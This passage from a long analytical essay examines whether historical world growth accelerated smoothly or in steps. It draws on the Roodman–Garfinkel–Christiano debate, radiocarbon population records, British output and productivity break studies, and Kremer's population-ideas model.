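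These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are equally compatible with one continuous acceleration. He welcomed them, but they support a different version of the model from the one he fitted in his paper. The post says that the farming transition was about as smooth as the industrial one. In the fitted model it was much sharper, with an exponent of 2.4, and took about 2,400 years. With the industrial exponent of 0.094, it would have taken about 61,000 years, which is closer to the history in the post.

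Even a good theory of thresholds would not necessarily rule out a singularity because, as Roodman points out, an endless series of ever-faster modes adds up to one. Suppose that every mode lasts eight doublings and doubles 150 times as fast as the one before, roughly as Hanson estimated. Each mode then lasts 1/150 as long as its predecessor, and all the modes after any given one together last 1/149 as long as it did. Output would therefore become infinite soon after the next mode began. It stays finite only if the sequence ends or the increases in speed shrink, and the fitted equations do not determine whether either will happen.

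## Can the world data tell steps from gradual acceleration?

The fullest argument over the two models took place in 2020, in the comments under Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He had found very little evidence that *B* was 1 between the start of farming and the twentieth century. Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged different parts of his case. None of the three trusted the early figures much, but they disagreed about what to believe given such poor data.

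### Growth before 1500

Garfinkel expected no simple law to describe population before farming, because human evolution and climate probably explain most of its rises and falls. He had hoped that genetic studies would help, but a commenter pointed out that genetic diversity can shrink while the population grows, for instance when one tribe wipes out and replaces another, and Garfinkel agreed that the studies were probably no use here.

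He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and thought many of the later figures were also close to armchair guesses. He fitted the growth equation to them anyway, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. *B* was always significantly below 1, but it was not significantly above 0 until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

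When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, *B* became significantly positive much earlier. That result came mostly from the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and it disappeared when he left that interval out. Both models imply slow growth before farming spread, so the interval does little to distinguish them.

Kremer's figures show no acceleration between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. Population grew by 0.071 per cent a year up to 1 CE and by 0.061 per cent a year over the next fifteen centuries. A hyperbola with *B* at 0.5, drawn through his figures for 5000 BCE and 1 CE, becomes infinite in about 1035. With HYDE's higher figures, the date moves to about 2005, but the curve still gives 3.6 billion people in 1500, more than eight times Kremer's estimate. Fitting a curve to two points is a crude test, and plagues and collapsing empires may have held growth back. Still, if growth followed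 a single accelerating curve, such shocks or errors in the data must explain much of the slow growth between 1 CE and 1500.

Christiano preferred to compare growth before and after 1 CE. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that this depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. If Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500 are right, a constant growth rate between them implies a population of 231 million in 1 CE, which is almost exactly HYDE's figure. Replacing Kremer's 1 CE estimate alone with HYDE's would therefore remove the acceleration.

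Roodman tested his estimate by lowering all the GWP figures in proportion to their uncertainty, and then by raising them. *B* moved only from 0.55 to 0.49 or 0.62. This suggests that errors in the same direction throughout the series would not change the estimate much, but the test does not cover an error at 1 CE alone.

Roodman objected that the question is whether *B* exceeds 0, not whether it equals 1, and this objection also applies to the regression. Garfinkel's interval comfortably excludes 1 but extends to 0.5, which is about what Roodman gets when he fits his model to world population. Garfinkel called the criticism completely valid. He had focused on *B* = 1 partly because some of his archaeological evidence was too rough to distinguish smaller values from 0. If the data are at all reliable, his regression is decent evidence against strict proportionality, but it is very weak evidence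 against a singularity.

### Why a closer fit can mislead

Roodman also objected that nobody can judge a fit without stating how the errors are assumed to behave. If population is written as a curve plus an error term, the formula matches the data perfectly whatever the curve is, even if it is the Manhattan skyline, to use his example. Standard regressions assume that errors are independent, and long runs of errors on the same side of the curve, like those in Hanson's fits, violate this assumption.

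This matters because the Bayesian information criterion, the rule that favoured Hanson's modes over a hyperbola, counts every data point as fresh evidence. For two models with average squared errors *S*₁ and *S*₂, and with *k*₁ and *k*₂ adjustable numbers, it gives the second model an advantage of

$$\Delta = n\,\ln\frac{S_1}{S_2} - (k_2-k_1)\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of data points. The odds in favour of the second model are roughly *e* to the power Δ/2.

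Suppose the first model is a hyperbola with three adjustable parameters. The second joins three growth modes end to end and has six parameters: a starting size, three growth rates and two dates. Its average squared error is 30 per cent smaller than the hyperbola's. A historian has made ten independent estimates of population, and a compiler then fills the gaps between them by interpolation. For simplicity, suppose the interpolation leaves both models' average squared errors unchanged.

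| Data points | Gain from closer fit | Penalty for three extra numbers | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 5 to 1 for the hyperbola |
| 30 | 10.7 | 10.2 | about even |
| 100 | 35.7 | 13.8 | 55,000 to 1 for the growth modes |

The last row reflects no more information about the past than the first, because the compiler has only copied the same ten errors into more rows. Interpolating at constant growth rates would favour the growth modes even more.

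Real estimates have the same problem even without interpolation. A plague that kills a fifth of the population leaves it below the curve for centuries, so a fit to population levels counts the plague again at every later date. By a common rule of thumb, if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.82, 100 points carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Kremer and Roodman avoid most of this problem by predicting each observation from the one before it.

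Even so, the number of data points affects Roodman's results. When he used annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, his estimate of *B* fell from 0.55 to 0.43, and the model failed both of his checks on its errors. With one figure per decade, it passed one check, for whether the actual values are spread evenly over the range of predictions. Roodman says this may only be because a smaller sample makes a bad fit harder to detect.

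Garfinkel replied that he would count it as support for a hyperbola if *B* were not significantly below 0.5, given good data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic error term. His own regression used ordinary errors, and he granted that Roodman's approach might give a different answer. He put little weight on the result either way, because the data were so poor that he would believe only a very obvious pattern.

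### Does the simpler model deserve a head start?

Christiano thought that a model's extra adjustable numbers counted against it. A model with more of them has to spread its initial probability over more possibilities, so each one starts out less likely. Suppose a transition could have happened at any of ten dates. A model with two transitions then has 45 possible pairs of dates, and if all are equally likely beforehand, each gets 1/45 of the model's probability. If only one pair fits the record, it must fit 45 times as well as the simpler model does for the evidence to favor neither model.

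Garfinkel could answer that the dates are not equally likely, since historians had strong reasons besides world totals for singling out farming and industry. For example, foragers who move around can't accumulate much capital, and economies that run on plants and muscle have much less energy than those with coal. He thought such differences mattered at least as much as simplicity.

Christiano objected that Garfinkel was dismissing one kind of guesswork while relying on another. If we distrust ancient population figures because they reflect their authors' beliefs, he argued, we should also distrust the traditional view that history has two great revolutions. That seems too harsh, since we know without any population estimates that people once lived without crops or steam engines. The objection is fairer when applied to the idea that growth was constant between those changes, which no historian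 observed.

They also disagreed about which part of history matters most. Christiano expects acceleration to come after some number of doublings, so he gives each doubling similar weight. Output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times afterwards, so by his weighting the last five centuries are more than half of the evidence, and growth certainly accelerated during them. If acceleration is equally likely in any year, each year gets the same weight, and those centuries are only 4 per cent of the record.

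Garfinkel did not think the later centuries could distinguish steps from gradual acceleration under either weighting. A transition that takes a few hundred years and reaches different countries at different times also looks like smooth acceleration in the world total. The spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas then added a surge in population that may be unique.

Garfinkel was not strongly attached to constant growth within each era, and leaned towards irregular growth under a rough ceiling. Christiano objected that a theory of unpredictable revolutions amounts to little more than the claim that growth sometimes accelerates. Garfinkel accepted this but replied that the more ignorant view may be the right one. It probably is for the period before 1500. But almost any set of population figures is compatible with an irregular past, so agreement with the data supports this view less than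 it would support its rivals.

### The 1820 test

Roodman provided the most direct test, and his own model did badly. He fitted it only to data up to 1700, then simulated 10,000 paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the probability of output that high was only about 0.05 under the model. In the discussion with Garfinkel, he put the probability at about 0.1, which would fit if he was also counting equally surprising low values.

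A single result at that level is weak evidence, since a correct model produces one every ten or twenty tries. But Roodman repeated the exercise for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only the earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than the model predicted, even though the data by then included the fast growth up to 1820. All three values were above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, a run of three such values somewhere among 14 dates would occur about once in ninety attempts. The four values since 1990 were low.

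A step in the growth rate would leave this kind of pattern. The hyperbola would underestimate output while growth was jumping, then overestimate it once growth had settled at its new rate, because the hyperbola keeps accelerating. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and told Garfinkel that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

The test favours growth modes less than it appears to, however. A growth-mode model fitted to data up to 1700 would have had no industrial mode. Hanson's farming mode, with its doubling time of 909 years, gives growth of 10 per cent between 1700 and 1820, but actual growth was several times that. This outcome would have been less likely under the growth-mode model than under Roodman's. The growth-mode model fits the nineteenth century only because Hanson could add a mode after seeing that century's data.

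Roodman's model may also fail because it assumes that the shocks in one period are unrelated to those in the next. Christiano pointed out that a stagnant doubling is more likely to be followed by another stagnant one, and the same presumably goes for fast ones. If shocks lasted longer in the model, three good periods in a row might not be surprising, even on a hyperbolic path. So the test is fairly strong evidence against a smooth curve with independent shocks, but much weaker evidence that *B* is 0 within each era.

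Industry does not explain all of the early surprise. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which Garfinkel attributes largely to American crops and expanding markets. Cold Takes later returned to the dispute and called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The fit does seem ambiguous, but "reasonable" overstates it for the centuries between 1 and 1500.

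### Counting radiocarbon dates

Garfinkel thought that archaeology offered better evidence on farming. Living things take in a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date old charcoal, bone or seeds by measuring how much is left. In 1987, the archaeologist John Rick first proposed using the number of such dates as a measure of population, according to *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP* (2023).

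The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, so researchers need a calibration curve to turn each measurement into a spread of possible calendar years. They then add up the spreads for all the finds in a region. The result, a summed probability distribution, should rise and fall with population, but it can't show how many people there were.

Most of the graphs Garfinkel looked at show a short burst of growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as in the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. This counts against a growth rate that rose steadily with population. However, Garfinkel was reading published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he thought there was about a one-third chance that the graphs were no use in settling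 the dispute. Roodman called this part of the work his favourite. Christiano was unimpressed because the simulated histories he had looked at, from models of continuous but random growth, were just as irregular.

A later study by Lima, Gayo and colleagues, *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024), covers more of the world. They used a global database of radiocarbon dates, chose the eight regions where they least suspected gaps in the research, and estimated when the trend broke in each.

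| Region | Rise begins, years ago | Estimated break, years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

The breaks are spread over 8,000 years, so if they are real, a world total would show a long, gradual acceleration even if every region had changed abruptly. The table also includes Australia, whose people were foragers, which is a reason not to link every break to farming.

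But the method can't show that the changes were abrupt. It fits straight lines to the summed dates and assumes exactly one break per region. Steady exponential growth is curved on an ordinary scale, so two straight lines always fit it better than one, and the method will produce a break even where the growth rate never changed.

Lima and colleagues also found waves of growth lasting 365 years on average, among foragers as well as farmers. Within most waves, growth first sped up as population rose and then slowed down. They interpret this as people benefiting from cooperation until they begin to compete for resources, and see the same process in the Industrial Revolution. But their method may explain the shape. They smoothed the data over 200 years and selected periods of uninterrupted growth. A smooth curve has zero growth at a trough and again at the next peak, so growth has to rise and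 then fall in between, whatever the cause.

### One farming transition or many?

The breaks can disappear when researchers pool regions. Silva and Vander Linden (2017), in *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, combined radiocarbon dates for Europe and the Near East and found nearly continuous exponential growth, with no lasting break from the trend among earlier foragers. After correction for lost remains, the growth rate was 0.034 per cent a year, enough to increase population more than fivefold in 5,000 years. If *B* were 0.5, this increase should have more than doubled the growth rate. The pooled record therefore fits neither a permanent jump at the start of farming nor continuous acceleration. It does contain a bulge that began 7,800 years ago, when farming was spreading through Europe, and lasted about 500 years.

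Skeletons provide a check that does not depend on counting dates. A growing population has many children, so its cemeteries contain a larger share of young people. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) measures time from the local arrival of farming, not by calendar date, so that places that adopted farming at different times can be compared at the same stage. The skeletons show no sign of growth among foragers. After farming arrives, the share of young skeletons points to about 720 years of growth, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability.

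This is better evidence for a sudden change than the breaks in the table, but the change differs somewhat from the one in Hanson's model, where growth continues at the faster rate. Here, farming seems to have raised the number of people the land could support, and growth slowed once the population reached that number. World population could still have grown for thousands of years as one region after another went through the same rise.

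Other regional records are even more irregular. In *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024), summed radiocarbon dates from part of northern China's Central Plains suggest fast growth from 6000 to 5600 BCE, an apparent decline from about 5400 to 4400, another surge from 3500 to 3000, and then another decline. Yet the number of sites rose roughly exponentially across the period. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) shows growth from 8,100 years ago to a peak 600 years later, then about a thousand years of decline. The counts of settlements and houses in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) also show booms and busts, so these swings are unlikely to be only a product of radiocarbon dating. Of the three readings of the record, the irregular one fits these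 regional histories best.

### What the dates leave out

Biases in radiocarbon counts can imitate the patterns in dispute. Old remains decay or wash away, so a population that never grew would still leave fewer ancient finds than recent ones. In Silva and Vander Linden's study, correcting for this loss lowers the growth rate from 0.044 to 0.034 per cent a year, a change about fifty times the margin of error they give for either figure. If remains do not disappear at a constant rate, the loss can also create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

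Farming may also have changed how many datable remains each person left behind. Christiano doubted that the method could track growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made. Suppose farmers left three times as many datable remains as foragers, and a region took 500 years to switch to farming. The count of remains would then grow by 0.22 per cent a year even if the population did not, which is more than six times the corrected European rate. This would look like a burst of population growth at the start of farming. Skeletons are a useful check because the share of children in a cemetery does not depend on how much charcoal or other datable material each person left.

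Archaeologists also choose what to date. Lima and colleagues found many dates in Southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after. They attribute this pattern to research habits and gaps in the database. The calibration curve adds false peaks, and Silva and Vander Linden suspect that their largest peak, about 9,500 years ago, is one of them.

*Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) reports matching growth cycles on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, often in step with solar activity. The same problem complicates this result. Solar activity affects how much radioactive carbon forms in the air, and therefore the calibration curve, so an artefact could also appear on every continent at once. Settlement data support the European cycle, which makes that cycle more credible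 than the worldwide match.

*A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) goes further and calls summed distributions "not rigorous or robust". It argues that the usual confidence intervals make the problem worse because they make an unreliable curve look certain. Its alternative treats the dates as random events whose frequency can change, and estimates when the changes happened instead of assuming one change per region. This should produce fewer false peaks. The method still requires the dated samples to be representative, and no statistical method can supply the missing data from unexcavated sites.

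Radiocarbon is also least useful for the centuries just before industrialization. Archaeologists use it less systematically to date sites from historical times, and the central Mediterranean record is already hard to interpret after about 800 BCE. A slow acceleration between 1 and 1500 CE, which would be the strongest evidence for a single curve, might therefore not show up in these records.

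## Was the Industrial Revolution a break in the growth record?

England has far better records than the world as a whole. Historians can use estate accounts, tithing payments, wage books and parish registers to estimate its output, wages and population back to the thirteenth century, often decade by decade. These records give some idea of how abruptly growth changed in the first country to industrialise, but they cannot establish how the world economy grew.

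### How to test for a break

A structural break is a lasting change in the behaviour of a series, such as a move from one trend growth rate to another. A failed harvest doesn't count, because output soon returns to its old path. The usual test compares a straight trend with one that bends. If *x* is the logarithm of output and *T* is the date of the suspected break, the bent trend is

$$x_t = c + \beta t + \delta\,\max(0,\;t-T) + u_t$$

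Trend growth is *β* before the break and *β* + *δ* after it, and *u* is the deviation from trend in each year. If *δ* is further from zero than chance would explain, that is evidence of a break.

This works well when the researcher has a reason to pick *T* in advance. Someone who tries 500 dates and keeps the best one will often find an impressive apparent bend in a series that has none, so a break found this way needs stronger evidence. If every bad decade lowers output permanently, the series can also wander in ways that look like a change of trend. And as with the radiocarbon counts, an apparent break may be a gradual curve.

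### Output per person since 1270

*British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) estimates output by adding up what each part of the economy produced. For livestock farming, for example, it estimates the number of animals and how much milk, meat and wool each one yielded. The data are weak for some periods, including 1493 to 1553, which the book calls a "statistical Dark Age" for agriculture.

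On their figures, output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700, an average growth rate of 0.16 per cent a year, but the gains came in bursts. *English Economic Growth*, an earlier paper by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, found the strongest growth during the Black Death and in the second half of the seventeenth century. The plague killed nearly half the population and left the survivors with more land each, which raised output per person once but did not make it grow faster afterwards.

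Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, separated the plague's effect from the trend. They extended the series to 1913 and fitted trends with several bends. (The figures cover England up to 1700, then Great Britain, and the United Kingdom after 1870.)

| Series | Period | Trend growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1270–1663 | 0.03 |
| | 1663–1707 | 0.84 |
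| | 1707–1822 | 0.27 |
| | 1822–1913 | 1.03 |
| Total output | 1270–1348 | 0 |
| | 1352–1476 | −0.15 |
| | 1476–1781 | 0.60 |
| | 1781–1913 | 2.04 |

The trend in output per person changes in 1663, 1707 and 1822, while the trend in total output changes in 1781. The dates differ because population growth also sped up. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860, so total output could accelerate for decades before the average person became much richer.

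The 1781 break is the one to compare with the world record because both concern total output. Britain's growth rate more than tripled at that break, which is hard to reconcile with Nielsen's denial of any industrial take-off, although he was writing about the world rather than Britain. But growth before 1781 was already about eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode. Some of that growth was recovery from the plague, although on the fitted trend, output had returned to its pre-plague level by about 1560 and kept growing at the same rate for another two centuries.

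The dates are less certain than they look. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' account, and then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. They call such models descriptive devices. Greasley, Madsen and Wohar had earlier allowed for two breaks in much the same series, extended to 2011, and found them in 1582 and 1853.

Crafts and Mills also tried a flexible trend that can change a little every year. Its margins of error were so wide that no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant, and even nineteenth-century growth per person could not be distinguished from zero at the usual significance level. They reasonably thought it absurd to conclude that modern growth might not exist. The bent trends have much narrower margins only because they are constrained to be exactly straight between breaks.

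The assumption of a constant growth rate fails for Britain's total output after 1781. A curved trend fits better, with growth rising to 2.3 per cent a year in 1857 and then declining. Growth in industrial output peaked at 3.0 per cent in 1842. Britain therefore did not simply move from one constant growth rate to another, as a strict growth-mode model implies.

### Slower growth during industrialisation

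Historians once thought the change was much sharper. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which output rose sharply in the late eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised that growth downwards in the 1980s. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley found that industry grew about a third more slowly than existing figures indicated, and that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as those figures indicated.

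The two findings go together because the revision hardly changed the estimates for the mid-nineteenth century. Output that grows by 3 per cent a year for 70 years starts at about 12 per cent of its final level, while output that grows by 2 per cent a year starts at about 25 per cent. Slower growth during industrialisation therefore means the country was already richer when industrialisation began, so more of the growth must have happened earlier.

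*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports Crafts's estimates that national product per head grew by 0.31 per cent a year from 1700 to 1760 and 0.35 per cent from 1780 to 1801. Growth barely changed, even though those decades included the spinning machines and James Watt's steam engine. The new industries were still a small part of the economy, and Crafts found in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004) that steam had a small and long-delayed effect on productivity.

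Later evidence has reversed part of this revision. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts used new research showing that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. Fewer workers therefore joined industry afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than the 1980s figures implied, though still more slowly than older writers believed. In a 2021 review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts concluded that growth had accelerated gradually, without a "take-off".

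### When did productivity start to grow?

Output per person can rise because people work more days or because a plague leaves them more land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to isolate productivity, meaning output for given amounts of land, labour and capital. In their simplest version, the amount of land is fixed and

$$\ln w = \phi + \ln A - \alpha \ln L$$

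Here *w* is the real daily wage, *L* is population, *A* is productivity and *φ* is a constant. The number *α* measures how strongly wages fall as population grows on the same land.

They used the Black Death to measure *α*, because it changed the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to productivity. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages down. They estimated *α* at 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by 62 per cent even if productivity stays the same. They treated any lasting change in wages that population could not explain as a change in productivity.

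In the 1630s, wages and population were almost exactly where they had been around 1300. Productivity had therefore grown little in the meantime, since otherwise the same number of people would have earned more. After the 1630s, wages and population tended to rise together, which had not happened before.

Bouscasse and colleagues allowed average productivity growth to change twice in their model. They fixed the later break at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the earlier one from the data, considering the decades between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600. In the simplest version, the probability that the break came before 1680 was only 73 per cent, but their fuller models also gave strong evidence for 1600.

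The growth rates depend much more on the model. If the model is right, each range in brackets has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true rate.

| Productivity growth, per cent a decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land less important after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

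Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the version in the bottom row, which allows land to become less important in production. They estimate that land's importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860. Coal and steam engines supplied energy that had previously required pasture, food crops and woodland, so a growing population depressed wages less than before. The model can therefore explain the rise in wages with much less productivity growth.

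Output still grew just as fast during the Industrial Revolution, but the preferred model attributes more of that growth to reduced dependence on land. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to label coal's replacement of land as productivity growth depends on how detailed a model one uses. The break in 1810 therefore looks large if that replacement is counted as productivity and modest if it is not.

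The preferred model may also separate the two stages too sharply. Data on land rents and capital begin only in 1760, so the model holds land's importance constant until then. But coal supplied 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and half of it in 1700, according to figures the paper reproduces from the historian E. A. Wrigley. Some of the productivity growth after 1600 may therefore have been an early stage of the same move away from land, in which case the two breaks could be parts of one long transition.

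Revisions of the paper by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson have kept the same starting date for growth but lowered the estimated rates. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes a draft with growth of 4 per cent a decade after 1600, followed by a rapid acceleration. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) gave 3 per cent a decade, rising to 6 per cent from the 1770s. The published figures are 2 and 5 per cent.

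The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates from wages, rents and returns on capital that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the gap to an error in Clark's better-known series, which created a spurious fall of more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark has since corrected the error, but most of the gap over the whole period remains. Robert Allen's separate estimates for farming rise by 162 per cent over the same 350 years, which is much closer to Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate than to Clark's.

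The apparent conflict with Broadberry and colleagues is easier to resolve. Their estimates of output per person rise over the centuries while daily wages stagnate, and they suggest that people may have worked more days a year. When Bouscasse and colleagues include estimates of days worked, their estimated growth rates rise to 3 and 6 per cent a decade, but the estimated start of growth hardly changes. Apart from a one-off gain from the plague, the output figures also have almost no trend before the seventeenth century. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether sustained growth began around 1600 or in the 1660s.

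### Constant gains with occasional jumps

Philippon describes the periods between breaks differently, finding that productivity rises by equal yearly amounts. He had no direct measure of British productivity before 1890, so he derived one from income per person. To do this, he had to assume that hours of work and capital's share of income were constant, which he calls "heroic assumptions".

With British productivity in 1890 set to 1, his estimate stays at about 0.4 until 1650. It then rises by 0.0014 a year until 1830, and by about four times as much, 0.0058 a year, until the First World War. Growth starts at 0.35 per cent a year in 1650, falls gradually to 0.2 per cent by 1830, jumps to 0.8 per cent and falls gradually again to about 0.5 per cent. If this is right, the long acceleration came entirely from the jumps around 1650 and 1830, and growth slowed between them.

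The jumps are better supported than the slowdowns. Before 1900, growth was so slow that constant absolute gains and constant percentage growth gave almost equally accurate forecasts. Longer working hours could also explain some of the rise after 1650. Philippon notes that someone forecasting from the data as they arrived would not have understood the break of 1830 until about 1850.

For the United States, where the data are better, he used a formal test that searches for breaks at unknown dates. It found one, in 1933, though he thinks the true date could be anywhere from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. The yearly gain in productivity more than tripled. Relative to the level of productivity at the time, the new gain was about four times as large as Britain's after 1830. A list of great breaks that ends with the Industrial Revolution may therefore leave out one of the largest.

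Jones and colleagues find a similar change in China around 1980, when productivity went from stagnation to rapid growth. They also show that a single jump in the yearly gain can look like the acceleration that exponential growth would produce. The economist Robert Solow noticed the American break in 1957 while studying data for 1909 to 1949. Because of that jump, the test Jones and colleagues use cannot distinguish constant gains from constant percentage growth with Solow's data alone. They needed several more decades of data.

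### Theories with a switch

Growth can switch to a new regime even if nothing sudden happens to technology. In *Malthus to Solow* (2002), the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott describe an economy with two ways of producing the same goods. Farming needs land, which is fixed, while industry needs only labour and capital. Knowledge of both improves at constant rates from the start, but nobody uses the industrial method until it pays. With wage *w*, cost of capital *r* and capital's share *θ*, that happens when industrial productivity satisfies

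$$A_S > \left(\frac{r}{\theta}\right)^{\theta}\left(\frac{w}{1-\theta}\right)^{1-\theta}$$

The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output when industrial productivity is 1. Before the threshold, population grows slowly at a constant rate and income per person stays flat. Afterwards, people and capital move into industry over a few generations, and income per person starts to grow.

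The fall in the importance of land after 1760 fits this theory well. The two centuries before 1800 fit it less well, because the theory has no stage in which English productivity and living standards rise slowly before industry takes over. One could plausibly reply that coal, trade and early manufacturing were already part of the industrial method, but that would make the date of the switch harder to test.

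In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, slow accumulation eventually causes a switch to faster growth. A larger population produces more new technology, and faster technical change makes education more valuable. For a long time, this effect is too weak to matter. Once the population is large enough, the slow-growth equilibrium disappears, parents invest more in each child's education, and growth speeds up. The model implies that in the centuries before 1750, technological progress accelerated slowly and, towards the end, income per person rose slightly.

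Crafts and Mills say that their results match this two-stage acceleration, with one increase in the 1660s and another in the 1820s. Those two increases do match, but growth per person also fell by two-thirds in 1707, from 0.84 to 0.27 per cent a year, which the theory does not predict. Perhaps the late seventeenth century was an unusually good period and 0.27 was the underlying rate, in which case the results fit the theory better.

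Kremer's theory that more people produce more ideas explains the late surge without a switch, because the same process gradually speeds up. It therefore implies positive productivity growth long before 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that it implies growth of 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. They multiply the growth rate in Kremer's estimates of world population, 0.6 per cent a decade, by their *α* of 0.70.

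Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 does not rule out growth of 0.4 per cent a decade, which is well within their range of −1 to 1 per cent and would have raised productivity by only 15 per cent between 1250 and 1600. In their simplest version, growth was 3.2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 per cent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810. This could be a gradual acceleration or a single step measured with error. The English data are a serious problem for theories in which productivity did not grow before 1750, but they are consistent with both a step around 1600 and slow accumulation.

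England's wages could have risen after 1600 without the economy entering a new regime. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population responded so weakly to income that a plague's effect on wages would take more than a century to fade by half. In their model, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually double wages even in a Malthusian economy. This could explain earlier golden ages, such as those of Song China and Holland, when incomes stayed high for generations before falling back. An observer in 1700 would have had little reason to think that England's higher wages would last longer.

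### How a local break disappears in the world total

Even if growth in one country did jump overnight, the world total would barely register it at first. Suppose a country produces 1 per cent of world output, and its growth suddenly rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent a year. Everyone else continues at 0.2 per cent. The country's output starts at 1/99 of everyone else's, and the ratio rises by 1.8 per cent a year. The two are equal when

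$$e^{0.018\,t} = 99, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.018} \approx 255 \text{ years}$$

| Years after the jump | Country's share of world output | World growth, per cent a year | World output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 27% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 255 | 50% | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 69% | 1.44 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 93% | 1.88 | 32 |

In the year of the jump, world growth rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, far too little to show up in any historical estimate. It then accelerates smoothly for centuries, even though both growth rates are constant.

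English energy use followed a similar course. By Wrigley's figures, coal use grew by an average of 1.9 per cent a year between 1560 and 1850, and all other energy use by 0.3 per cent. Total energy use grew by 0.7 per cent a year up to 1700 and by 2.5 per cent a year between 1800 and 1850. Much of the acceleration came from coal's growing share, but coal use itself also sped up, from 1.8 to 2.8 per cent a year, so aggregation does not explain all of it.

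An economist with only the table's world totals could easily mistake them for hyperbolic growth. Over the first 255 years, output rises 3.3-fold and its growth rate rises fivefold, which implies a spurious scale effect *B* of about 1.4. Extending that curve gives a singularity 67 years after the end of that period. World output would then be growing at only 1.6 per cent a year, and its growth rate would never exceed 2 per cent.

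## Why did growth accelerate, and why did the acceleration stop?

The leading explanation of the acceleration is a feedback between population and ideas. Ideas, unlike land, are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. A better plough takes the same effort to invent however many farmers copy it. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, ten times as many people will have ten times as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. In a Malthusian economy, better technology then supports a larger population, which has still more ideas.

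### From two assumptions to a singularity

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, showed how this feedback leads to the growth equation. Let output *Y* depend on technology *A*, population *P* and land *T*:

$$Y = A\,P^{1-\lambda}\,T^{\lambda}$$

The number *λ* measures how important land is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount of land is fixed, so we can set *T* to 1, and output per person is then *A* divided by *P* to the power *λ*. Better technology raises it and crowding lowers it. The Malthusian assumption is that population grows or shrinks until output per person is back at some constant level *m*, which gives

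$$P = \left(\frac{A}{m}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

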